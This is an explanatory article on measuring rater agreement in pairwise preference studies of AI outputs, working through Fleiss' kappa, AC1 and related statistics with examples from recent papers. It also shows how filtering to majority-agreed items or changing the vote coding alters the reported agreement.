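# Low agreement between raters in pairwise preference studies, and what happens when only majority-agreed items are analysed

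## How a pairwise preference study works and how agreement is calculated

A pairwise preference study compares two systems by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. Researchers use this method for language models, image generators and other systems whose outputs can't be marked right or wrong. A short story or a research report has no correct answer, for example, but most people can say which of two they prefer. The researchers give both systems the same prompt, show the two outputs to several people, and repeat this for anywhere from a dozen to several thousand prompts. They use the votes to calculate one system's win rate over the other. They also use them as training data and to check automated judges, the language models that many groups now use instead of human raters to compare or score outputs.

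Raters who compare the same two outputs often disagree, so papers report an agreement statistic alongside the win rate. Many use Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971. The value is often low, and it isn't obvious what a low value implies about the win rate or whether researchers should drop the prompts on which raters split. Both questions depend on what the statistic measures.

### The design of a study

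An item is one comparison between two outputs for a prompt. A rater, often called an annotator or labeller, is a person who judges items. A vote is one rater's choice on one item.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes the complete rater instructions, which makes the study a convenient model. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the same query. They saw the query at the top and the two reports side by side, labelled "Report 1" and "Report 2" at random. The researchers removed anything that could identify the system behind each report. Each expert read both reports in full, picked the better one and wrote one to three sentences on the main reason. At least three experts judged every pair. The instructions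 asked them to consider whether the report answers the query and how useful, complete and coherent it is, but set no fixed weights, partly because the researchers wanted to record how people trade these off. Before an expert's votes counted, the expert had to match the researchers' own answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs.

Lv and colleagues did not let raters declare a tie. They had concluded from pilot studies that a tie option makes borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data, so they forced a choice and relied on having several raters to compensate for uncertain judgements. However, a rater who sees no difference then has to pick at random, and two such raters will disagree half of the time. Other groups allow ties. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of images and could call any pair even.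 This records when a rater has no preference, but it also adds another way to disagree, since one rater may call a tie where another picks an image.

Random screen order protects the win rate against raters who favour the left-hand output, or whichever they read first, because over many items this habit helps both systems equally. The habit still affects agreement, and the direction depends on whether the order is shuffled separately for each rater, which papers do not always mention. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, shuffled it for each rater, so a shared preference for the left-hand output shows up as disagreement about the systems. If all raters of an item see the same order, the same preference produces agreement that reflects the outputs' position rather than their quality.

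The three or five raters who judge an item are a small sample of the people who might have judged it. Each item has an item preference probability, p_i, which is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers output A on that item. If p_i is 0.95, almost any panel will choose A, but if it is 0.55, a panel of three will choose A by majority only 57% of the time, and a second panel of three could easily reverse the result. Researchers cannot observe p_i directly, so they estimate it from the share of votes for A, which with three raters can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

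### Vote share, majority win rate and majority label

Researchers commonly turn votes into a score for system A in one of two ways, and they call both scores the "win rate". The vote share is the percentage of all votes, across all items, that go to A. The majority win rate is the percentage of items on which most raters chose A. To calculate it, researchers first reduce each item's votes to a majority label, which is the most common vote.

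A's vote share and its majority win rate can differ greatly, because the majority label records only which option won each item, not the margin. If every item in a study splits two to one in favour of A, A's vote share is 67% and its majority win rate is 100%.

The majority win rate also depends on the size of the panel. Suppose p_i is 0.6 on every item. The expected vote share is 60% for any panel size, but the expected majority win rate is 65% with three raters per item and 68% with five, and it climbs towards 100% as the panel grows. Two groups could therefore study the same systems with the same kind of rater and report different majority win rates only because one group used more raters per item.

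A single study can use both individual votes and majority labels. In *Loupe* (2026), five raters judged each of 300 pairs of videos without a tie option. The researchers reported how often people preferred their system as a share of individual votes, with 500 votes for each of three video generators. They then tested an automated judge against the majority label of the five raters. Each measure suits its purpose, but a reader comparing the results with another paper's has to check whether a figure is based on individual votes or majority labels.

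Ties complicate both the vote share and the majority label a little. For the vote share, researchers usually score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then average over the raters, as in the image study. Ties are harder to handle for the majority label because they can leave an item with no most common vote, as when three raters vote A, B and tie.

### Fleiss' kappa, step by step

In an example with ten items, three raters per item and no ties, the items receive 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 votes for A.

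| Votes (A–B) | Number of items | Majority label | Pairs of raters who agree | Agreement on the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 3 | A | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 2–1 | 4 | A | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 1–2 | 2 | B | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 0–3 | 1 | B | 3 of 3 | 1 |

A has 19 of the 30 votes, a vote share of 63%. It wins seven of the ten items, a majority win rate of 70%.

Kappa starts from raw agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen raters of the same item gave the same vote. For an item with n raters, of whom a chose A and b chose B, the agreement is

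agreement on the item = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

The numerator counts the pairs of raters who agree and the denominator counts all pairs, with each pair appearing twice in both. A 2–1 item gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3. Raw agreement is the average over items. Four items here are unanimous and six are split, so

raw agreement = (4 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.60

Some of that agreement would occur even if nobody looked at the outputs. Imagine raters who vote blindly but choose A as often as the real raters did, 19 times in 30. Two of them would both say A with probability (19/30)², and both say B with probability (11/30)²:

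chance agreement = 0.401 + 0.134 = 0.536 (rounded from the exact sum)

Fleiss' kappa rescales raw agreement so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.600 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.14

The raters' agreement was therefore 0.064 above chance, out of a possible 0.464, or about one seventh. If raters can also choose a tie, the calculation is the same but ties form a third category, which adds a third term to both sums. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

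With only ten items, changing one of the thirty votes can change kappa substantially. If the dissenting rater on one of the items A won 2–1 had also chosen A, raw agreement would be 0.667, chance agreement 0.556 and kappa 0.25, nearly double its original value. A's vote share would rise from 63% to 67%, and its majority win rate would stay at 70%.

There is a shortcut for two-option data. When A and B each receive half of the votes, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the formula collapses to

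kappa = 2 × raw agreement − 1

The shortcut would give 0.20 for the ten items instead of 0.14, and the difference comes entirely from A's larger share of the votes.

In *GREP* (2026), five computer graphics researchers compared 15 pairs of AI-generated room scenes. They were unanimous on 11 pairs and split 3–2 on the other four. Five raters form ten pairs of raters. All ten agree when the vote is unanimous, and four agree when it splits 3–2 (three within the majority and one within the minority). That makes 11 × 10 + 4 × 4 = 126 agreements out of 150, or 84.0%. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68, close to the published value of 0.677.

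Two relatives of Fleiss' kappa are also very common in this literature. Cohen's kappa is for exactly two raters and calculates chance agreement from each rater's own vote totals instead of the pooled votes. Studies with larger panels often average it over all pairs of raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing votes and ordered scales, such as "much better" to "much worse", and it includes a correction for small samples, which raises the ten-item result from 0.14 to 0.17. The correction hardly matters on large, complete data with unordered votes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had panels of five art experts compare 1,836 pairs of Chinese paintings on five aspects each, and kappa and alpha were both 0.373.

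### What levels of agreement are usual

The research-report study by Lv and colleagues is one of the larger recent ones, with 5,651 pairs, each judged by three experts. Raw agreement was 71.4%, the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). The data set has no fixed "system A", because the reports came from several models and settings, so the votes don't systematically favour one label. The shortcut therefore applies, and kappa is 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428.

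If experts split in the same proportion on every pair of reports, raw agreement of 71.4% would mean that about 83% preferred one report and 17% the other. Real pairs vary, and some will be near 100–0 and others near 50–50. Kappa alone cannot show whether the split is the same across pairs or varies between them.

The published figures for unanimity and raw agreement are nearly consistent. With exactly three votes per pair, 57.8% unanimity implies a raw agreement of 0.578 + 0.422/3 = 71.9%, half a percentage point above the published figure. A fourth vote on some pairs, which the instructions allow, could explain the gap. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each query and avoided pairing a strong report with a weak one, which makes the judgments harder and lowers agreement. They also discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth vote. This raises the reported agreement,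 because the 5,651 pairs appear to be the ones that were left. Agreement also varied by subject, from a kappa of 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

Other studies from 2026 report similar levels of agreement. *MSBench*, a benchmark for generated videos, measured agreement on only 30 pairs that several raters had all judged. Casu and colleagues had six raters compare 120 pairs of answers from language models. They left out one rater who agreed with the others less than the others agreed among themselves, so their agreement figure covers only the remaining five.

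| Study | What raters compared | Items | Raters per item | Ties | Raw agreement | Unanimous items | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | research reports | 5,651 | 3 | no | 71.4% | 57.8% | kappa 0.428 |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | images | 400 | 3 | yes | 83.8% where both raters chose a side | not given | kappa 0.49 |
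| *MSBench* | videos | 30 | 3 | yes | 63.3%, or 77.0% where both chose a side | not given | kappa 0.36 |
| Casu and colleagues | language model answers | 120 | 5 | yes | not given | not given | alpha 0.47 |
| Zhao and colleagues | paintings by human artists | 1,836 | 5 | yes | not given | 42.4% | kappa 0.373 |
| *GREP* | room scenes | 15 | 5 | no | 84.0% | 73.3% | kappa 0.677 |

Some columns are not fully comparable across rows, because unanimity is harder to reach with five raters than with three, and a tie option changes what counts as agreement. The high kappa for room scenes comes from 15 pairs drawn from the same six scenes and judged by people from one profession, so it is a weak benchmark for other studies.

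Other studies report similar raw percentages. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three raters judged 500 pairs of short stories, and any two of them agreed on between 76.8% and 84.8% of the pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) collected agreement figures from earlier evaluations of report-writing systems, and those given as percentages were 68%, 68.4% and 84%. Agreement among the paper's own experts was lower, at 55.0%, partly because it counted as a disagreement any case where one expert called a tie and another made a choice, and partly because several of the six systems were close in quality.

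As a rule of thumb, when two raters compare the same two outputs and both pick a winner, they agree about three-quarters of the time, sometimes slightly more, and kappa is usually between 0.35 and 0.5.

### The temptation to keep only the agreed items

An agreement score of 0.4 looks poor by the standards of neighbouring fields. Social scientists who use Krippendorff's alpha commonly ask for at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below 0.667. Of the six studies in the table, only the one with 15 room scenes scores above 0.667. Lv and colleagues describe their 0.428 as "moderate", following a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Landis and Koch chose the cut-off points using their own judgment and offered no evidence for them.

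An author whose finished study has a respectable win rate but a low kappa can expect objections from reviewers. An easy way to avoid them is to apply a majority filter, which keeps an item only if enough of its raters agree, and report results for the remaining items. The threshold can range from a strict majority to unanimity. The filter removes the contested items, those on which the raters split. In the ten-item example, a unanimity rule leaves four items, of which A wins three. Kappa on those four items is exactly 1 because the rule has removed every disagreement, but the raters are no more reliable than before.

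How many items an agreement filter removes depends on the number of raters and whether they can choose a tie. With three raters and a forced choice, every item has a strict majority, so only a stricter rule can remove items. If ties are allowed or the number of raters is even, some items can have no majority. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which allowed ties and had three raters for most comparisons in its speech benchmark, excluded every comparison without a strict majority on overall quality.

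Researchers often have a respectable motive for dropping doubtful votes. The votes look like noise, and removing noise seems to make a test better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. Participants preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better", but in only 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better", which is not far above chance. The paper concluded that the weak preferences were too unstable and tested models only on the strong ones. This filter uses the strength of one person's preference rather than agreement between people, but the reasoning is the same.

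Hwang and colleagues ranked six report-writing systems with an automated judge and compared that ranking with the one from their experts' votes. They reported two rank correlations side by side, 0.40 on all the data and 0.60 on the comparisons where the experts agreed. If they had published only the 0.60, readers could not have known that it left out nearly half of the comparisons.

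## Why the same votes can give different kappas

Kappa depends on the raters, but just as much on which items they saw, how the researchers labelled the two outputs and how the formula defines chance agreement. Two analysts can correctly calculate kappas of 0 and 0.36 from the same votes.

### What kappa measures when there are two options

Suppose raters must choose A or B. On an item with preference probability p_i, two randomly drawn raters both choose A with probability p_i² and both choose B with probability (1 − p_i)². They therefore agree with probability

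p_i² + (1 − p_i)² = 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i)

Raw agreement is the average of this over all items. Chance agreement has the same form, but with p̄, the mean of the p_i, in place of p_i:

chance agreement = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄)

Subtracting chance agreement from raw agreement leaves twice the average of p_i² minus twice p̄². An average of squares minus the square of the average is a variance, so raters agree above chance by exactly twice the variance of p_i. Kappa divides this by 1 − chance agreement, which is 2p̄(1 − p̄), and the twos cancel:

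kappa = variance of p_i / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The denominator is the largest variance p_i could have with that mean, and the variance reaches it only if all raters agree on every item. Kappa is 0 when p_i has the same value on every item, whatever that value is.

Statisticians call this kind of ratio an intraclass correlation. The model in *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) splits each rating into an overall mean, an effect of the item, and noise. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from the items. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) interprets agreement statistics for two-option ratings the same way. In a preference study, kappa is the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between items.

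This ratio does not measure which system is better. If 90% of people prefer A on half of the items and 90% prefer B on the other half, the systems tie with 50% of the votes each, and kappa is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If 80% of people prefer A on every item, A is far ahead, but kappa is 0.

Under this formula, Lv and colleagues' kappa of 0.428, with votes balanced between the two labels, implies that p_i has a variance of 0.428 × 0.25 = 0.107 and a standard deviation of 0.33. A typical pair of research reports therefore had a p_i about 0.33 above or below 0.5, near 0.83 or 0.17, though individual pairs could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

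The p_i in the formula are the true probabilities, and vote shares from three raters are a poor substitute because they vary by luck as well. In the ten-item example, the variance of the observed shares is 0.099, and dividing it by p̄(1 − p̄) gives 0.43, three times the correct kappa of 0.14. With n raters per item, the correction is

kappa = (n × ratio from observed shares − 1) / (n − 1)

which gives (3 × 0.426 − 1) / 2 = 0.14. Fleiss' formula includes this correction because it counts pairs of different raters.

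### How the labels change the result

Calculating kappa requires a label for each vote, and researchers can choose the labels in several ways. They can record which system won. They can randomly number the two outputs of each item 1 and 2, keep that numbering for all raters, and record which number won. Or they can record whether the rater clicked left or right. The table applies these codings to a study in which 80% of people prefer system A on every item and the left-right order of the outputs is shuffled separately for each rater.

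| Coding | Chance of a vote for the first label | Mean | Variance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By system | 0.8 on every item | 0.8 | 0 | 68% | 0 |
| Arbitrary labels, fixed within each item | 0.8 on half of the items, 0.2 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.09 | 68% | 0.36 |
| By screen side | 0.5 on every item | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

When votes are coded by system, kappa measures whether raters agree on which prompts A wins and which it loses, after allowing for its overall lead. In this example, A's advantage is the same on every prompt, so there are no differences between prompts for raters to agree on. This is the right coding for finding out whether A is better on some prompts than on others.

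Kappa computed with arbitrary labels measures whether a second rater tends to pick the same output as the first. Most readers looking for an agreement figure want to know this, and it's also the relevant question for anyone who plans to train on the votes. Two raters of the same item pick the same output 68% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips, and the agreement that comes from A's lead counts as genuine.

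Coding votes by screen side fails when the order is shuffled separately for each rater, because "left" then means A for some raters and B for others. Two raters who both prefer A will click on opposite sides half the time, so kappa would be about 0 even if every rater preferred A on every item. If all raters of an item see the same order, side labels work like arbitrary labels.

For two options, the two valid codings are linked by A's lead, meaning its vote share minus B's:

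1 − kappa with arbitrary labels = (1 − kappa by system) × (1 − lead²)

With a vote share of 60%, the lead is 0.2 and the last factor is 0.96, so the coding hardly affects kappa. At 80%, the factor falls to 0.64. The coding therefore affects kappa most in studies with a clear winner.

Researchers don't need to shuffle the labels in practice, because the shortcut from the previous section, 2 × raw agreement − 1, gives the balanced result directly. Each shuffle would leave a slightly uneven split and a slightly different kappa. This statistic has several names. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, lists it as Bennett's S, which dates from 1954. *RupeeBias* (2026) calls it PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. Under either name, the formula extends to k categories as (k × raw agreement − 1) / (k − 1).

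Papers often don't report how votes were coded, but readers can calculate chance agreement from raw agreement and kappa as (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa). In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 72.1% of their picks and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421. Chance agreement was therefore about 0.52, which corresponds to a 60–40 split between two labels. With balanced labels, kappa would have been 0.44, so the coding made little difference in this study.

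### High agreement with a kappa near zero

Raters can agree on almost everything and still get a kappa of about zero when nearly all their votes fall into one category. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case from the construction of a benchmark that tests when an AI assistant should act on a user's remembered preference. Two annotators checked 400 short situations and decided, among other things, whether the user's request was natural and answerable. This was a yes-or-no quality check rather than a preference vote, and agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, but the same arithmetic applies to a preference study in which nearly all votes favour one option.

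One annotator accepted 397 situations and the other accepted 394. They rejected three and six respectively, and no situation appeared on both lists. They therefore agreed on 391 of the 400, or 97.75%. Two people who accepted situations at those rates without reading them would agree slightly more often:

chance agreement = (397/400 × 394/400) + (3/400 × 6/400) = 97.77%

kappa = (0.9775 − 0.9777) / (1 − 0.9777) = −0.010

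The result depends almost entirely on a few rejections. If each annotator had rejected as many situations as they did, but with one in common, kappa would have been 0.21, and with three in common it would have been 0.66. Lu and colleagues point out that agreement on the dominant answer does not show that annotators agree on the exceptions.

The same annotators also judged whether the remembered preference should guide the answer in each situation. The benchmark's intended answer was yes for half of the situations and no for the other half. The annotators agreed on 99.25% of these judgements, and kappa was 0.985. They also judged whether the two situations in each pair were properly matched. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0.000 because one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199.

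If every answer from both annotators is the same, kappa is zero divided by zero and has no value. Lu and colleagues print a dash in that case. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports 0.00 for two attributes, one on which two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and another on which they agreed on all 14. The formula cannot produce 0 from perfect agreement, so the second zero must come from a software default or a reporting convention.

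In preference studies, the paradox appears when one option is better on almost every item and researchers label the votes by system or by expected winner. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) includes a validation set in which most items were meant to have the same kind of winner, and people agreed on 49 of 50 comparisons. The paper leaves out Cohen's kappa because of the skew. Labelling the options arbitrarily would have removed most of the problem, since 98% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.96 when the labels are balanced.

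### Gwet's objection and Kraemer's reply

The statistician Kilem Gwet attributes the paradox to the way kappa uses all the ratings to calculate how often raters would agree by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) reports his objection that this amounts to assuming raters assigned every rating at random. But raters who accept 99% of situations may have read them all and found little wrong.

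Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on the paradox, gives the general formula, which for two options reduces to

chance agreement in AC1 = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

The chance agreement in AC1 equals 1 minus the chance agreement in kappa. Both are 0.5 when votes split evenly, and they move in opposite directions as the split becomes uneven. At a 95–5 split, chance agreement is 0.905 for kappa and 0.095 for AC1. For the 400 *PairPref* situations, AC1 is 0.98.

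Helena Kraemer, a biostatistician, rejects the idea that kappa fails in such cases. Moons and Vandervieren report that she and her colleagues hold that hardly any measure can be very reliable when the subjects are nearly all alike. Reliability here means how well ratings tell items apart. The variance formula supports her point, because when items hardly differ there is almost no variance for the ratings to detect.

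*UrduSpeech* (2026), a collection of speech recordings, shows why it can be a mistake to dismiss a low kappa as a paradox. Fleiss' kappa for the quality ratings was 0.141. The paper attributes this to the consistently high quality of the recordings and points to 87.67% "adjacent" agreement, meaning ratings at most one point apart. But 92.78% of all ratings were 4s or 5s. If two people drew ratings at random from that mix, both would get a 4 or 5, and so be within one point of each other, 86% of the time. If the items behind the agreement figure had a similar mix, 87.67% is barely better than random draws would produce.

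*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) applies this reasoning to its own results. It compared the stages at which models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed in 7,763 cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but over 96% of each company's failures fell into the same stage, so the agreement expected by chance was 93.0%. Kappa was 0.29, which the paper calls more honest than the raw percentage.

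*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to raw agreement. Three trained raters scored 5,364 language model answers on six qualities. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28, although all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to skewed scores. The low alpha still shows that the raters' scores did little to separate the answers.

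AC1 can also mislead, because it can be high even when raters ignore the items. If two raters each say yes at random 95% of the time, without looking at the items, they agree on 90.5% of items on average, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90. For skewed yes-or-no checks, it's better to report how many items each rater rejected and how many both rejected, as Lu and colleagues did.

A blinded preference study with random screen order is different, because raters who don't read the outputs can't favour system A. They would give A half of their votes and agree 50% of the time. Gwet's criticism fits this case well, because in the example with an 80% preference on every item, kappa by system subtracts 68% for chance instead of 50%.

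AC1 also depends on how the votes are labelled, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem. In that example, AC1 is 0.53 with coding by system and 0.36 with arbitrary labels. The shortcut, 2 × raw agreement − 1, gives 0.36 under either coding. James criticises Bennett's S for assuming that all categories are equally likely, which is a fair objection for most labelling tasks. But in a forced choice with blinded outputs and random order, the design makes that assumption true for anyone who votes without reading the outputs.

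The choice of statistic can change which raters look more consistent. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder by four pairs of clinicians. One pair had a lower kappa than another (0.600 against 0.737) but a higher AC1 (0.840 against 0.820). In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators judged whether answers were complete and said yes in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. The same study's picks had almost the same kappa, 0.421, although these values imply that annotators agreed on about 88% of the yes-or-no judgements and only 72.1% of the picks.

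### Ties and degrees of preference

A tie option creates more ways to calculate agreement. Suppose two raters judge 200 items. They both choose A on 60, both choose B on 60 and both call a tie on 10. On another 60 items one rater calls a tie and the other picks a side, equally often A and B. They pick opposite winners on the remaining 10. The same 400 votes then give these results:

| Treatment of ties | Agreement statistic |
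|---|---|
| Third category, chance from the observed votes | 0.45 |
| Third category, all three categories equally likely | 0.48 |
| Middle of an ordered scale, linear weights | 0.58 |
| Middle of an ordered scale, quadratic weights | 0.69 |
| Leave out every item on which either rater called a tie | 0.85 |

The last method gives by far the highest figure, but it covers only 130 of the 200 items and discards most of the cases where the raters disagreed. It measures only how often raters choose the same winner when both have a preference. A paper that uses this method should also report the share of items left out.

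The standard method treats ties as a third category. The main decision is then how to set chance agreement. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, examined this in data from an annual machine translation competition. Judges ranked five translations at a time, with ties allowed, and each ranking yielded ten pairwise comparisons. The organisers assumed that "better", "worse" and "tied" were equally likely, which sets chance agreement at one third and gives a kappa of 0.487. But only 16.8% of comparisons were ties. Using the observed frequencies raises chance agreement to 0.374 and lowers kappa to 0.454.

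Bojar and colleagues also showed that one third is the wrong figure for chance agreement even if judges click at random. The interface offered five ranks, so two randomly ranked translations would tie one time in five, and chance agreement would be 0.36. They preferred to use the observed frequencies because they wanted to know how often the actual judges would agree by chance, and some judges call ties far more readily than others.

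Researchers can also give partial credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, which can raise measured agreement a great deal. Hwang and colleagues, who counted such cases as disagreements, add in a footnote that half credit would raise their 55.0% agreement to 82.9%. Half credit can't produce that figure, because giving it to all of the remaining 45.0% of comparisons would add only 22.5 points, bringing agreement to 77.5%. Full credit on 27.9% of the comparisons would produce 82.9%. Either way, their low agreement comes much more from experts who differed over whether there was a winner than from experts who chose opposite winners.

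On scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better", kappa also depends on how partial disagreements are counted. Ordinary kappa counts "much better" against "slightly better" as a complete disagreement, even when both raters prefer A. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when votes are close together. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the distance between two votes. Quadratic weights make it proportional to the square of the distance, so small differences are penalised very little. Krippendorff's alpha can also give partial credit for close votes in larger panels.

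Weighted kappa suits scales on which neighbouring steps mean nearly the same thing. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, two raters scored how easy models were to access and deploy. They disagreed only between levels 2 and 3, and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912. Weighted kappa suits preference scales less well, because one of the steps changes the winner. On a four-point scale without ties, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are neighbours. If two raters choose these options, quadratic weights give them 8/9 of full credit, the same as if they had chosen "A much better" and "A slightly better". Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when raters often disagree about which output won. It's safer to calculate one statistic for the winner and another for the strength of preference.

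Finally, some papers report the reliability of a panel's average alongside that of a single rater. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha was 0.571 for one annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, while the intraclass correlation for the panel means was 0.802. Averages are more stable than single grades, so the higher figure is not evidence that individual annotators agreed better than the alpha indicates.

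### Similar systems lower agreement

The choice of systems affects agreement even when the raters, instructions and formula stay the same. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their experts' agreement for subsets of the six systems.

| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% |
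| All six | 55.0% |

These figures are percentages, with ties counted as a separate answer, so they cannot be compared with kappas. If the researchers drew systems evenly, each pair of systems appeared in only about 40 of the 600 comparisons, and the gap between 55.3% and 73.1% is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The direction of the gap is plausible, however, and the older translation data show the same pattern. Those data included work by professional translators, which judges usually recognised as better. When Bojar and colleagues removed the professional translations, kappa fell from 0.454 to 0.403.

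When two systems are similar, p_i is closer to 0.5 on many items, which lowers raw agreement. A study of two nearly equal systems will therefore usually have lower raw agreement than a study of a strong and a weak one, even if its raters are just as careful. So it is unfair to judge a paper by whether its agreement matches that of earlier work on different systems.

Kappa by system can fall even when raw agreement rises. Suppose 80% of people prefer A on half of the items and 80% prefer B on the rest. Raw agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.36. Now replace B with a much weaker system, so that 95% prefer A on four-fifths of the items and people split evenly on the others. Raw agreement rises to 82%, but kappa by system falls to 0.27, because A now wins on most items and the items differ less from one another. With arbitrary labels, kappa would rise to 0.65.

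### Where the verbal labels come from

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). Values up to 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch recommended these cut-offs to practitioners as a useful guide despite the lack of evidence for them.

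The bands have lasted because they are convenient, but they can't account for any of the choices described above. For the study in which 80% of people prefer A on every item, agreement is "poor" by system-coded kappa, "fair" by 2 × raw agreement − 1 and "moderate" by AC1. Papers also apply the bands to statistics they were not designed for. *RupeeBias* uses them to call its PABAK values "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the bands are inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa.

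The level of agreement needed depends on the purpose, according to the statistics notes *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. A hospital that acts on one doctor's diagnosis needs that doctor to agree with others. A preference study usually averages hundreds of votes, and the precision of its win rate depends on more than kappa.

The conventional thresholds fit evaluations of generated text particularly badly. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) analysed 135 papers with human evaluations from ten years of text generation conferences and found that most of the data failed the usual reliability tests. These failures may not make the evaluations worthless. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, which they published in 2018, argued that people differ in how they judge language for reasons that researchers cannot eliminate. It warned that trying to reduce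 disagreement could reward text that is less like natural human language.

The 2019 paper recommends correlation as another measure of reliability. This helps with rating scales, where two people may rank texts in the same order even though one gives lower scores throughout. It adds little when raters must choose between two outputs. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the correlation between two randomly chosen raters of the same item is the variance of p_i divided by p̄(1 − p̄), which is equal to kappa.

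The table below lists suitable statistics for common study designs. For each design, a reader can work out most of the other statistics if the paper reports raw agreement, the vote share and how the researchers coded the votes.

| Design or question | Suitable statistic | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: do raters pick the same output? | 2 × raw agreement − 1 | Counts one system's overall lead as agreement |
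| Forced choice: do raters agree on which items A wins? | Fleiss' kappa, coded by system | Near 0 if A's lead is the same on every item |
| Ties allowed | Fleiss' kappa with three categories | Give the share of ties and the chance agreement |
| "Slightly" and "much" better | Kappa for the winner, plus weighted kappa or ordinal alpha for strength | Weighted statistics give credit for opposite winners |
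| Missing votes or unequal panels | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on the coding in the same way as kappa |
| Yes-or-no checks with a rare answer | Kappa and AC1, with counts of the rare answer | AC1 can be high for raters who never look |
| Average scores from a panel | Intraclass correlation for the average | Does not describe a single rater |

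## How far low agreement weakens a result

Low agreement between raters seriously weakens the claim that most people would prefer a particular output on a particular item. It does much less harm to the claim that system A beats system B overall, and can even make the vote share more precise. Whether new raters would give the same result also depends on how many raters took part and who they were, which kappa doesn't measure.

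### The label on a single item

A majority label is "right" only in the sense that it matches what most of the population would choose. If p_i is 0.8, a panel of three picks the population's favourite 90% of the time. If p_i is 0.6, a panel needs about 40 raters to do as well. When raw agreement is low, p_i is close to 0.5 on many items, and a new panel would reverse many of the labels. This matters to anyone who trains a model on the labels or tests an automated judge against them.

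Adding raters helps, because an average of several ratings is more reliable than one rating. *k-Rater Reliability* argues that researchers who use averages should report the reliability of those averages, which it calls k-rater reliability. It is the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of averages, each from a separate panel of k raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts it from the reliability of one rating, r:

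reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The paper tested this on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 10. Raters gave each pair 13 new ratings in each of two rounds, and the paper compared the two sets. Reliability was 0.574 for one rating and 0.940 for the mean of 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from the single-rating figure.

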